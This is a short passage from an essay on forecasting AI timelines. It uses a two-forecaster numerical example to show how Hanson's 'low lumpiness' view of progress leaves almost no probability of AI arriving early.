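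Low lumpiness also made a mistake about distance matter more, and Hanson's reasoning left very little room for one. Suppose two people in 2019 both expected to wait a century. One believed in a single great lump that might come in any year, and so gave an 18% chance that it would come within 20 years. The other believed in many small steps, with a standard deviation of 10% of the expected wait. Arrival within 20 years would then be eight standard deviations from the average, or practically impossible.
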